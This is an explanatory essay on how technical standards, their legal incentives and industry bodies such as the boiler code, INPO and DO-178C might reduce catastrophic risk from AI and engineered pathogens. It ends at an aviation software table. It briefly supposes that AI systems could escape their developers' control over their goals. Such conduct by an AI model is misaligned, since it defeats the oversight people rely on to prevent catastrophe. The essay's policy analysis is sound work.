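# Technical Standards for AI Safety and Biosecurity as a Way to Reduce Long-Term Catastrophic Risk

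## What are technical standards, and why do longtermists care about them?

A technical standard is a document that sets out requirements, methods or definitions for repeated use. Standards specify the dimensions of a shipping container, the way a laptop joins a Wi-Fi network and the tests a boiler must pass. Some people who worry about human extinction think standards could also lower the risk from two newer technologies, advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and the engineering of viruses and bacteria. They want certain safety practices used everywhere, such as testing AI systems for dangerous abilities before release, or screening orders for synthetic DNA so that manufacturers do not sell the genes of a dangerous virus to a stranger. Writing such a practice down as a standard gives lawmakers, insurers and customers something definite to ask for.

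### What counts as a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define a standard as a document that is based on consensus, approved by a recognised body, and provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use (Electropedia, *standard*, 2013). Circular A-119, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issues to US agencies, gives a longer definition that includes management practices as well as dimensions and test methods, but excludes institutional codes of ethics and professional standards of personal conduct (OMB, 2020). Under the circular's definition, an AI company's statement of values is not a technical standard, but a specified procedure for testing its models could become one.

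OMB describes a voluntary consensus standards body as one that lets interested parties take part, keeps any single interest from dominating, gives objectors due process and a way to appeal, and decides by general agreement, which need not be unanimous. A trade-law reader from the Jean Monnet Program (2025) distinguishes standards, which are voluntary, from technical regulations, which are mandatory. A law can make a standard mandatory by citing it, which lawyers call incorporation by reference.

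Many standards have little to do with safety. O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung suggest in an Effective Altruism Forum essay that perhaps most standards exist to make products work together or to make information easier to get. Such standards spread for different reasons than safety standards do, as Cihon (2019) explains with simple game theory in *Standards for AI Governance*. A phone that can call every other phone is more useful than one that can call only its own model, so once a common standard exists, manufacturers gain by following it and no one needs to police them.

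Firms often have too little incentive to take safety precautions, because part of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose an accident at either of two rival firms would damage both. A precaution costs the firm that adopts it 3 units and is worth 2 to each firm. If both adopt it, each gains 1. If only one does, it loses 1 and its rival gains 2. Each firm therefore does better by not adopting the precaution, whatever its rival does, so neither adopts it and neither gains anything. Now suppose a firm that adopts the precaution also receives a certificate worth 2 to that firm and nothing to anyone else. Adopting then yields 3 instead of 2 if the rival adopts, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival does not, so both firms adopt it.

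The numbers are invented, but Cihon has this structure in mind when he writes that standards against shared harms need enforcement and a benefit reserved for those who comply. His main example is ISO 14001, the environmental management standard. Certification can cost more than $100,000 per facility, yet companies held over 360,000 certificates in 171 countries in 2017, partly because a certificate improves their reputation with environmental regulators. Cihon adds that ISO 14001 has plainly not solved the larger environmental problems, and that this should temper hopes for AI standards.

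### One requirement in three forms

Standards also differ in what they fix. Take the requirement that a pressure vessel, a closed steel tank holding gas or steam, must not burst. A drafter could write it in any of these ways (the figures are illustrative):

| Type of standard | The requirement | What a checker looks at |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | The maker shall use mild steel plate at least 10 mm thick and weld every seam on both sides. | The plate and the welds |
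| Performance | The vessel shall hold 1.5 times its working pressure for 30 minutes without leaking or stretching permanently. | The result of a pressure test |
| Management-system | The maker shall identify the ways a vessel could burst, name a person responsible for each, train its welders, keep records, and revise its procedures after any failure. | The maker's procedures and records |

A prescriptive standard can reject a design that is as safe as one it accepts. In a thin-walled cylinder, the stress around the wall is roughly *pr/t*, the pressure times the radius divided by the thickness. A tank with a radius of 0.5 m, a 10 mm wall and a pressure of 2 megapascals (about twenty atmospheres) has a stress of 100 megapascals. Mild steel begins to stretch permanently at around 250 megapascals, so the safety factor is 2.5. A maker with steel twice as strong could halve the wall to 5 mm and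 keep the same factor. Her tank would be no more likely to burst and would meet a performance standard that required a safety factor of 2.5, but it would fail a prescriptive standard that required a 10 mm wall.

For this reason OMB tells federal agencies to prefer performance standards where feasible, while noting that many standards mix both kinds. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, makes the same point with the example of a water pipe. A manufacturer who must use copper of a given gauge cannot switch to stainless steel, however well it performs. But a performance standard requires somebody to know which test results show that a product is safe. Engineers know this for steel tanks because they understand how tanks fail. Where they lack that understanding, a management-system standard may be all that anyone can write. It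 gives the weakest assurance about the product itself, because a company can follow an excellent procedure for finding hazards and still miss one.

### Who checks

Conformity assessment means checking that a product, process or organisation meets a standard. For the tank, the evidence might come from a laboratory's pressure test, an engineer's judgement after inspecting the welds, or an auditor's review of the maker's records. Someone then uses that evidence to state that the tank meets the standard. This statement is called a supplier's declaration of conformity if the maker issues it, and certification if an independent third party does. Laboratories and certifiers can themselves be accredited, which means that an accreditation body has examined them and attested that they are competent. Certificates can become out of date, so many schemes add surveillance, which means repeating some of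 the checks at intervals or testing products bought off the shelf.

Carnahan and Phelps say a supplier's own declaration that its product meets a standard is enough when a faulty product would do little damage, when penalties deter cheating, or when the authorities can pull bad products off the market. Catastrophic risks fit these conditions badly. Nobody can recall a pathogen that has begun to spread, or an AI model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), and a fine means little after a catastrophe. Standards against such risks therefore need independent checking more than most standards do.

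A standard also needs the right scope. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot. If the standard covers the cord but not the heating element, it cannot show that the pot is electrically safe, however carefully the laboratory tests the cord.

### The longtermist concern

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is among the most important moral tasks of the present. Its defenders argue that people who live centuries from now will matter as much as people alive today, that there could be vastly more of them, and that our actions now can affect whether and how they live. Critics dispute each claim, perhaps most often the last, because few actions have effects that anyone can foresee over centuries. Longtermists usually reply that preventing extinction is one such action. Extinction is permanent, so lowering the chance of it this century affects every century that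 follows. A longtermist intervention is an action chosen mainly for its effects on the long-run future.

Longtermists rank engineered pandemics and advanced AI high among catastrophic risks because the technologies behind them are only a few decades old and have no long track record. By contrast, humans have survived volcanoes, asteroids and natural disease for some 300,000 years, which suggests that these threats are unlikely to cause human extinction in any given century. A designer could in principle give a pathogen traits that seldom occur together in nature, such as high lethality and a long period of spread without symptoms, and because pathogens replicate, a small group could cause global harm. With AI, longtermists worry that developers will build systems more capable than themselves and fail to control the systems' goals, or that people will use such systems to make weapons. In 2019,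 Cihon listed risks from lightly regulated AI competition that ranged from biased systems to threats to human existence.

In laboratory work, biosafety means preventing accidental exposure or release, with measures such as gloves, ventilated cabinets, and training in handling needles. Biosecurity means preventing theft and deliberate misuse, with measures such as locks, background checks, and screening of DNA orders. The two can conflict. For example, a freezer label that names the virus inside helps staff avoid accidental exposure, but it also helps a thief find the virus.

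People who aren't longtermists also have reason to want good standards for AI safety and biosecurity, since a pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be a disaster on any moral view. But longtermists judge a standard mainly by how much it reduces the risk of the most extreme catastrophes. They would consider a laboratory standard a poor intervention if it prevented a thousand minor infections but did nothing to prevent a release that could kill billions, even though it would make laboratory workers safer.

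### Cihon's case

Cihon wrote his report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre concerned with risks to humanity's survival. He starts with competition between countries, which may try to attract AI companies by regulating less than their neighbours. He grants that researchers seldom observe such races to the bottom, because laws and investments are slow to move, but he thinks this inertia is less dependable in AI because of the stakes. He favours international standards because the system for setting them already exists and rival governments already use it.

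The most distinctive part of Cihon's argument is that standards can build trust between rivals. A laboratory that published everything about its methods might give others dangerous capabilities, but if it published nothing, its competitors would be left to assume the worst. By credibly and publicly committing to a known standard, it can tell outsiders something about how it works without disclosing the work itself. Agreeing on definitions and measurements can also make stronger agreements easier to reach later. Cihon cites the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, a framework that preceded the binding Montreal Protocol, and proposes a standard way of measuring what AI systems can do that later treaties could use.

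He also expects standards to spread good practice beyond the organisations that invented it. ISO 27001, an information security standard, had nearly 40,000 certificates in 159 countries in 2017. For AI, he imagines starting with a checklist on which researchers would record, before beginning a project, what the system is meant to do, how they have made it robust and how they will monitor and control it. Later versions could sort projects by risk, set precautions for each level and bring in outside certifiers, perhaps with monitoring of large amounts of computing hardware.

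Standards are also supposed to reduce risk by making safety routine. People who fill in a safety checklist every time they train a model, perhaps because the training software will not start without it, may come to treat safety as a normal part of the job, and the whole field would come to share that focus. This is the weakest part of the case, because Cihon supports it with general theories of how institutions shape behaviour, and a checklist can just as easily become a form that people fill in without thinking.

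Cihon acknowledges that standards could speed up the AI race that worries him, because they make trade easier and development cheaper, which draws more money into AI. He argues that enforced safety standards, along with greater trust, can offset this effect. Whether they do depends on which standards get written first, and his analysis of that is discouraging. Companies readily write standards that help them sell, but they have less incentive to write them for activities further from any sale. Cihon knows of no precedent for standards that govern fundamental research, where a dangerous new capability might first appear. In a post for United Nations University's *AI & Global Governance* series, he also concedes that malicious actors can ignore a voluntary standard and that rivalry between governments could politicise the standards bodies.

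### From practice to law

O'Keefe and colleagues ask how a good safety idea for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did, becomes compulsory. They find that in the United States the path often has four steps. First, safety experts in industry, working through loose networks, develop practices and converge on the better ones. Second, a private standards body turns some of these practices into standards through a formal consensus procedure. Third, if the government regulates the field, it can write suitable standards into domestic law. Fourth, international bodies such as ISO try to harmonise the standards across countries, so one country's standard may shape practice in many others. The European Union often reverses the second and third steps, passing a law in general terms first and leaving the detail to later standards.

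They claim that lawmakers commonly regulate technology this way and will probably continue to, not that it is the best way. If they are right, people who discover how to make AI safer but stay away from standards bodies may see the law adopt somebody else's practices. Standards can also help without becoming law. They give outsiders a minimum against which to judge a developer, and they save newcomers from having to work out a practice themselves. American antitrust law also gives genuine standard-setting special protection, which makes it less risky for competing laboratories to cooperate on safety.

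The essay acknowledges several drawbacks. Industry employees fill many of the seats in standards bodies, so the companies that a rule would bind may end up shaping it. The procedures are slow, though usually faster than a government's. In his post for United Nations University, Cihon wrote that a standard normally takes no more than four years from start to publication. He considered this a strength, since the OECD's privacy principles had taken nearly forty years to gain any means of enforcement. Four years is still a long time in a field where developers release new models every few months. Democratic control is weak because the bodies are private. Many also charge hundreds of dollars for a copy of a single standard, although people can read the ones incorporated into US regulations for free. O'Keefe and colleagues add that standardization inherently favors uniformity, which leaves less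 room to try out different rules and see which work.

They suggest that a new standards body might do better, with standards that are free to read, rapid updates and leaders committed to the safety of transformative AI. But this proposal is in tension with the features that make governments willing to rely on standards bodies. OMB asks for balance, with no single interest in charge, so an organisation built around one concern would have to show that companies and sceptics had a real say. Including them would bring back some of the delay and industry influence that the new body was meant to avoid. Cihon, commenting on the essay, welcomed the idea but doubted that standards can easily influence the leading developers.

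For a standard to make a catastrophe less likely, several things have to happen in order. Someone needs a practice that works, and a standards body has to describe it precisely enough for outsiders to follow. Organizations then need a reason to comply, such as a law or a requirement from an insurer or large customer, and someone competent has to check that they do. Finally, compliance has to reduce harm. A DNA manufacturer can hold a valid certificate for screening its orders while a dangerous buyer goes to a competitor that does not screen.

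## What makes companies follow a voluntary standard?

Companies follow some standards without any pressure. When Blu-ray and HD DVD competed for the video disc market, governments had little reason to get involved, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023).

Some safety standards are also worth their cost to the company that follows them. A fire code, for example, protects the factory owner's own building. Other standards mainly protect people outside the company, such as the neighbours of a chemical plant, so somebody has to give the company another reason to comply.

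### The company's calculation

An invented example shows how strong that reason must be. Complying with a safety standard costs a company $2 million a year. If it does not comply, it runs a 5 per cent chance each year of an accident for which it would owe $20 million. The expected cost of that liability is 0.05 × $20 million, or $1 million a year. Even if compliance removed the danger completely, the company would be spending $2 million to save $1 million, so it declines. (A cautious owner might pay anyway, to avoid a small chance of ruin.)

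To reverse the choice, something has to add more than $1 million a year to the average cost of not complying. Any one of these changes would bring the company to the point of indifference:

| What changes | Break-even point | Working |
|---|---|---|
| Courts award larger damages | $40 million per accident | 5% × $40m = $2m |
| Victims trace more accidents to the company | 10% yearly chance of paying | 10% × $20m = $2m |
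| A regulator catches one violator in five each year | $5 million fine | 20% × $5m = $1m, plus the existing $1m |
| A regulator fines violators $4 million | 25% yearly chance of detection | 25% × $4m = $1m, plus the existing $1m |
| Customers refuse to buy from violators | $10 million of lost sales a year | 10% profit margin × $10m = $1m, plus the existing $1m |

Now suppose the accident would do $200 million of damage, but the company could pay only $20 million, which is all it has. The precaution costs $2 million a year and prevents an expected $10 million of harm, but it saves the company only $1 million, so the company declines. Higher legal damages would not change this, since the company could not pay them. A fine for non-compliance or a lost contract would help, because the company bears that loss before any accident, while it still has money to lose. The problem is most extreme for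 catastrophic risks, since no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

### Laws that cite standards

A voluntary standard gains force most directly through incorporation by reference, in which a law or regulation cites the standard, so that a company that breaks the standard also breaks the law. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs US federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies to carry out their policies. The Department of Energy's summary of the law, *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995*, describes this as a shift from developing standards to being a customer for them.

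The duty to use private standards has exceptions. Under the Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016), an agency can reject a private standard as "impractical", which includes any standard less useful than an alternative. An agency that writes its own standard instead must report its reasons. Agencies also still decide how much risk is acceptable. The Act directs an agency to private standards once Congress has given that agency something to regulate, but it puts no duty on companies and gives agencies no new power over them.

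Toy safety shows how a voluntary standard can become mandatory. ASTM International, a private standards body, published a voluntary toy safety standard called F963. According to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), Congress made it mandatory in 2008, and ASTM International's *Safer Children's Toys* said that all toys sold in the United States now had to meet it.

A regulation normally cites one edition of a standard, and that edition stays in force until the agency amends the rule, even if the standards body has already replaced it. The Office of Management and Budget asks agencies to review the standards they cite every three to five years. State building codes have the same lag. New Jersey adopted a set of 2024 codes in August 2026, and Mondaq's *Ready Or Not* (2026) advised builders to check whether a grace period covered projects designed under the 2021 code.

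Congress created a faster way for revised toy standards to become mandatory. According to CPSC's *Safety Standard Mandating ASTM F963 for Toys*, a revised edition takes effect 180 days after ASTM notifies the Commission, unless the Commission blocks it within 90 days. A similar rule could suit a technology that changes quickly, but it would let a private body change the law whenever the regulator fails to act.

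Incorporating standards into law can also hurt the finances of the bodies that write them, because many depend on sales and licences. In 2023 a federal appeals court in Washington held that a nonprofit could post incorporated standards online for free. *Building Codes Ruling May Inform AI Copyright Arguments* (Patel, 2026) reports that in April 2026 another appeals court found that UpCodes, a commercial website that republishes building codes word for word, was likely making fair use of them, and refused to block the copying for now. *IBR And Fair Use*, a legal commentary on Mondaq that favours the standards bodies, warns that such rulings threaten their funding. The public gains free access to the law, but a body that loses sales may depend more on fees from its members, many of which are companies that the standards would bind.

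### Presumption of conformity in the European Union

European product law gives companies a reason to follow a standard without making it compulsory. The European Commission asks a European standards body to work out the details of a law's general requirements. Once the Commission cites the finished harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, the standard carries a presumption of conformity. Authorities must then assume that a product made to the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, unless they can show otherwise. A company may meet the requirements another way, but it must then prove that its method is good enough.

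That proof can be expensive. Under the EU's Toy Safety Directive of 2009, a manufacturer can check its own toys and declare that they comply if it applies harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements. Otherwise, an approved outside body must examine the design. If the invented company had to spend $3 million a year to prove safety its own way, it would choose the $2 million standard, even though nobody would fine it for not doing so.

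Harmonised standards also replace national ones, so a company can use one document to sell in every member state. According to Kerry (2024), in *Small Yards, Big Tents*, only 20 per cent of the standards in the EU are harmonised, and the rest start from industry proposals. The arrangement, which the EU AI Act also uses, depends on the law behind the standard being enforced, because a company that expects to get away with an unsafe product has no use for an easier way to prove that it is safe.

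### Trade rules

The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty, binds governments and affects companies only through them. Article 2.4 requires a government that writes a mandatory product rule to base it on the relevant international standard, if one exists or is nearly finished. The government may depart from the standard if following it would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to meet a legitimate objective. Article 2.5 gives governments a further incentive to follow the standard. If a rule does so and pursues an aim such as safety or national security, the WTO presumes that it creates no unnecessary obstacle to trade, and a country that objects has to prove otherwise.

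Peru used Article 2.4 against the EU, which had reserved the name "sardines" for one European species. An international food standard allowed sellers to use the name for related fish if they added a qualifier, such as the country of origin. In 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the EU should have based its rule on that standard. It also held that Peru, as the complaining country, had to show that the standard would serve the EU's aims.

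These articles can lead many countries to write a good safety standard into law. But a country that wants a stricter rule than a weak international standard may have to defend that rule in a dispute. The exception in Article 2.4 and the burden of proof that Peru had to meet give such a country some protection.

The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade has two large gaps. It does not list the bodies whose standards count as international, although a WTO committee agreed on principles for such bodies in 2000. It also excludes services, so a rule about an AI system that customers use over the internet might fall outside it. Enforcement weakened in December 2019, when the WTO's Appellate Body stopped hearing appeals because the United States had blocked the appointment of new members. Governments that lost a case could then stall it by appealing.

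### Government contracts and research grants

Governments can also ask the companies they buy from to follow standards. In 2021 President Biden ordered NIST to issue guidance identifying standards and procedures for securing the software supply chain. In September 2022 the White House told agencies to obtain a self-attestation, a signed statement that the producer followed secure practices, from the producers of the software they used. Congress did not have to pass a new law. A company could refuse to sign, but it risked losing federal customers.

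The White House later withdrew the requirement just as easily. Mondaq's *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* explains that each agency now decides what assurance it needs, and may still use the old form or ask for a list of a program's components. Producers who had spent money to qualify lost some of their advantage over rivals who had not. Companies that expect such a reversal may put off investing.

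Research funders can attach conditions in the same way, including conditions on work they don't pay for. An institution that takes money from the US National Institutes of Health for research with recombinant or synthetic DNA must follow the agency's safety guidelines in all such research, including privately funded projects. Funders can also restrict where grant-holders buy DNA. But a company that needs neither public contracts nor public grants can ignore these conditions. In the invented example, the threat of losing government sales would change the company's decision only if those sales exceeded $10 million a year.

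### Negligence

A company that causes harm by failing to take reasonable care can owe damages even if no regulation specified what it should have done. Courts have to decide what reasonable care was. In medical malpractice trials, for example, expert witnesses help establish what a reasonable doctor would have done. A published standard is also useful evidence. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that complying with a standard can protect a company from liability, though not always.

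*The T.J. Hooper* (1932) is the classic American case on whether a company can defend itself by showing that it followed normal industry practice. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. They passed a safe anchorage at the Delaware Breakwater in fair weather, and each lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey. A weather station had broadcast a warning of fresh to strong winds that evening, but neither tug received it because the radio sets, which belonged to the tugs' masters, did not work. Only one company on the coast supplied its tugs with radios.

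Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway. A suitable radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and it gave crews warnings they could not get any other way. Four other tows had taken shelter that day after a milder forecast, which was unusually good evidence of what a careful master would have done. Hand wrote that reasonable care is usually what careful people in a trade already do, but a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", so courts make the final decision about what care requires.

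The decision was narrower than its most famous lines suggest, because Hand found that the industry had no settled custom to overrule. Some tugs carried radios and others did not. Even so, a company cannot safely assume that meeting an industry standard will protect it from liability when a better, inexpensive precaution is available. A new standard can also raise the level of care that courts expect from companies that never adopted it, by making the precaution widely known.

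In a 1947 case about another barge, Hand wrote that a defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. When the accident would do $200 million of damage, the invented company fails this test because it refuses to spend $2 million to prevent an expected loss of $10 million. It would still refuse if it knew a court would call it negligent, because it has only $20 million to lose.

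### Safe harbours

Some legislatures give companies more certainty through a safe harbour, a rule that protects them from some kinds of liability if they follow a named standard. Ohio created one for data breaches in 2018. It gives a business a defence against certain lawsuits if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as one from NIST or ISO.

A safe harbour matters most when a standard reduces a risk without removing it. Suppose compliance cuts the invented company's yearly chance of an accident from 5 per cent to 2 per cent. Its expected liability falls from $1 million to $400,000, saving it $600,000. If the law also protects compliant companies from liability for the remaining accidents, the saving rises to $1 million. The company would still need another $1 million in other incentives to comply, compared with $1.4 million without the safe harbour.

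Companies may do no more than the standard requires. If the company in the example discovers an extra precaution that costs $50,000 and halves the remaining risk, using it would not reduce the company's liability. If the law in 1928 had excused every tug that followed common practice, *The T.J. Hooper* would have given owners no reason to buy radios. A safe harbour also gives companies that help write the standard a reason to keep it weak. Ohio reduces the first problem by giving businesses a year to adopt each revision of their framework, but that works only if somebody keeps revising it.

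### Insurers

Insurance can weaken the incentive to be safe. If an insurer pays for every accident and charges everyone the same premium, the hypothetical company saves nothing by complying. An insurer can correct this by charging more to companies that ignore the standard. But a premium that fully reflected the risk would add only $1 million, which is what the company expected to pay without insurance, so it would still not comply. An insurer that charged much more would lose the customer to a rival. Insurers have more power when a company cannot operate without cover, perhaps because a law or a lender requires it. They can then refuse to insure any company that does not meet the standard.

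Insurers can also pay for knowledge that no single customer would buy. In 1893, fire insurers worried about the electrical displays at the Chicago World's Fair, and an engineer named William Henry Merrill came to inspect them. The next year he used the insurers' money to open a small testing laboratory, which became Underwriters Laboratories. It tested electrical goods and later wrote its own safety standards. One laboratory could examine a type of wire or lamp for many insurers, who could then use the results to decide what to cover. Insurers did similar work with boilers and, later, nuclear plants.

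Electrical fires were common enough for insurers to learn what caused them, and each one did limited damage. Insurers have no such record of engineered pandemics or loss of control over AI systems to use in setting premiums. They also cap their payouts. An insurer that will pay at most $20 million loses the same amount whether an accident does $20 million or $20 billion in damage, so it has no financial reason to ask for precautions that would prevent only the larger accident.

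## Where have safety standards reduced accidents?

Steam boilers, American nuclear plants and airliners all became much safer after engineers agreed on standards for building or running them. But technology and regulation changed over the same years, and there was no comparison group of boilers or aircraft without standards, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement the standards caused. The best evidence of cause and effect comes from ordinary workplaces, where governments have assigned some inspections at random.

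### Steam boilers

When a boiler's shell gives way, the superheated water inside turns to steam almost at once and can demolish a building. In 1865, three boilers exploded on the steamship *Sultana* on the Mississippi, and more than 1,500 people died. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), reports 159 boiler explosions in the United States in 1880 and more than 2,000 over the society's first decade. The country had about 100,000 boilers by 1890, so in an average year at least one in 500 exploded. Owners were also running boilers at higher pressures, typically 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 and 80 in 1890.

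In March 1905 a boiler explosion levelled a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. A five-person Board of Boiler Rules then drafted a short set of rules, which the state legislature endorsed. The rules limited cast-iron boilers to 25 psi and covered details such as rivets. Other states could write different rules, so a manufacturer might have to build the same boiler in several ways. In 1911 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) formed a committee to write a single code, and it published the 1914 edition in 1915. Volunteers, including boiler manufacturers and users, wrote the code. Some manufacturers opposed any limit on pressure, and John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler trade, accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company.

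The first code filled 114 small pages with rules on materials, construction, testing and maximum pressure. The pressure rule worked like the tank calculation in the first section. A seamless drum with a radius of 30 inches, made of half-inch steel plate that tears at 55,000 psi, would burst at about 55,000 × 0.5 ÷ 30, or 917 psi. With a riveted seam 80 per cent as strong as the plate, it would burst at 733 psi. The code divided this figure by a safety factor of 5, so the owner could run the boiler at up to 147 psi.

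An authorised inspector, who usually worked for a state or an insurer, checked each boiler during manufacture and signed a report on it. States added inspections of boilers in use. The California Industrial Accident Commission, for example, required a yearly examination inside and out, though it exempted farm boilers and some very small ones. Insurers inspected them too, and the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company had done so since the 1860s, long before the ASME code. ASME reported that by the early 2000s, 49 states and every Canadian province had written parts of the code into law.

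Boiler explosions became rare. The national association of boiler inspectors recorded 127 deaths from boilers and pressure vessels in the ten years to 2001, about twice as many as died in the Brockton explosion. *Pressure vessel safety*, an article in the *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Review*, credits codes and standards for the reliability of modern vessels. ASME calls the safety record of vessels built to its code outstanding. But neither of ASME's histories gives explosion counts for the years just after 1915, so they don't show whether the code changed the trend.

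Several other things made boilers safer. Steelmakers learned to produce more uniform plate, welded seams replaced riveted ones, and factories bought electric motors instead of steam engines, which moved boilers away from large numbers of workers. The code very probably helped too, because it limited excessive pressure and weak seams, which engineers knew caused explosions. Comparing states that adopted the code early with states that adopted it late would give a better estimate of its effect.

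### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor core melted. Little radiation escaped. A similar valve had stuck open eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, but the lesson had not reached the operators in Pennsylvania.

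The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already licensed and inspected plants. After the accident, the utilities set up a private body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), as a presidential commission had recommended. INPO describes its work in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (May 2026). It has about 375 staff, many on loan from the industry, and a budget of about $110 million, mostly from its members. An earlier NRC report calls the arrangement unusual because the utilities oversee INPO but also gave it the authority to press each of them to change.

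INPO's main standard sets performance objectives for 15 areas of a plant's work. INPO's members aim to exceed the legal minimum, so a plant can satisfy the NRC and still get a poor report from INPO. INPO also collects reports of equipment failures and mistakes from every plant. If a report suggests a danger at other plants, INPO can issue recommendations that all members must act on. If this system had existed in 1977, the operators at Three Mile Island might have known about the valve.

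Reviewers visit each plant about every two years, alternating full reviews by teams of roughly 18 to 25 experts with smaller visits. They watch the operators handle simulated emergencies, score the plant from 1 to 5 and report to the utility's chief executive. The chief executives must also attend a meeting about the evaluations, where those with poorly performing plants answer to their peers (Claims Journal, 2010). Michael Morris, who then chaired a utility with two reactors in Michigan, said he always knew how those reactors were doing and was less sure about two of his coal units.

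INPO keeps the reports confidential, and members may not use them to gain an advantage over competitors. Confidentiality makes it easier for plant staff to admit problems, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether a good score means a safe plant. One outside organisation, the industry's collective insurer Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, does see the reports and uses them to look for problems that could affect a plant's cover. In 2010 Jim Ellis, then INPO's chief executive, said the score was a factor in insurance costs, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. In its first fifteen years INPO also persuaded some companies to shut plants down or delay starting them until they had fixed particular problems.

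Ellis's figures show a large improvement. In the 1980s a typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year, and by 2010 the average reactor had no such shutdowns. Workers' routine exposure to radiation fell by a factor of six. Progress has been less steady since. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) reported that sudden shutdowns at US reactors rose from 39 in 2017 to 46 in 2018, and that the NRC had stopped routinely releasing the figures after ending its trends programme in 2016. With just under 100 reactors in the country, that was still only about one shutdown per reactor every two years. In 2024 INPO found another adverse trend and traced it to equipment including transformers and turbine generators.

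Automatic shutdowns are warning signs and are usually harmless. People fear meltdowns, but there have been too few to show a trend. American water-cooled power reactors had run for very roughly 500 reactor-years before the Three Mile Island meltdown and have run for about 4,500 since, with no other meltdown. Even if the risk per reactor-year had never changed, a single meltdown would have had about a 10 per cent chance (500 ÷ 5,000) of falling in the early period. The comparison is even weaker because the early period is defined as ending with the accident.

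Davis-Besse showed that a nuclear plant can appear safe while it is in serious danger. In 2002, workers there found that leaking boric acid had corroded a football-sized hole through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the cooling water. Both the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had visited the plant during the years when the corrosion was spreading. INPO began special reviews of this kind of corrosion in 2003.

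INPO's contribution is hard to isolate, even for shutdowns. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* points to the new regulations and stricter enforcement that followed the accident. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), by the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, lists INPO as one of several causes, alongside the utilities' own safety culture, a strong regulator and the NRC's greater use of risk analysis. Utilities also lose money whenever a reactor is off, so they would have wanted fewer shutdowns even without INPO. And because INPO covers every American plant, there are no similar plants outside it to compare.

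Utilities accepted close scrutiny from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) because an accident at one plant could close all the others. Joseph Rees's study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, takes its title from this situation. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission recommended a similar body for offshore drilling but recognised that copying INPO would be difficult, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*. Only 26 utilities owned the US nuclear plants, on 66 sites, while oil companies were more numerous, used more varied technology and worried about revealing trade secrets. The commission's co-chairman, William Reilly, stressed that INPO had worked as a complement to government regulation.

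### Airliners

Airliners crashed far more often in the early decades of jet travel than they do now. Between 1968 and 1977, a passenger boarding a commercial flight had about a 1 in 350,000 chance of being killed worldwide, according to Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT. Regulators needed a way to decide how reliable an aircraft's systems had to be, especially as electronics began to take over work from pilots.

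Regulators used the accident record to set a limit on catastrophic system failures in airliners. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible system failures that could each destroy it. To keep the total rate from rising, each failure could happen at most once in a billion flight hours. The US regulation requires only that a catastrophic failure be "extremely improbable", and the one-in-a-billion figure comes from Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance. The regulation also forbids any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely.

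Manufacturers cannot test whether a system meets a target of less than one failure in a billion hours. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would require about three billion hours without a failure, which would take a single aircraft more than 300,000 years. Engineers instead measure how often the parts fail and calculate how often the failures would coincide. Suppose two flight computers each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion, ten times better than the target. But if one failure in a thousand has a cause that disables both computers, such as a flood in the bay that holds them, the chance of losing both is about 1 in 100 million, ten times worse than the target. The calculation is therefore reliable only if engineers have identified the causes that could disable both computers.

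Software makes this problem harder. It does not wear out, and two computers running the same program will make the same mistake at the same moment. Engineers therefore have no trustworthy failure rate to put into the calculation. RTCA, a private body whose committees bring together manufacturers, airlines and government agencies, wrote a standard for developing software instead. The current edition, DO-178C, dates from 2011. The FAA accepts it as one way of meeting the regulations, and manufacturers almost always use it. The number of objectives that a developer must meet depends on what could happen if the software failed:

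| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: likely loss of the aircraft | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 |
| C | Major: a much heavier workload for the crew, perhaps injuries | 62 |
| D | Minor: a slight inconvenience | 26 |
| E | None | 0 |

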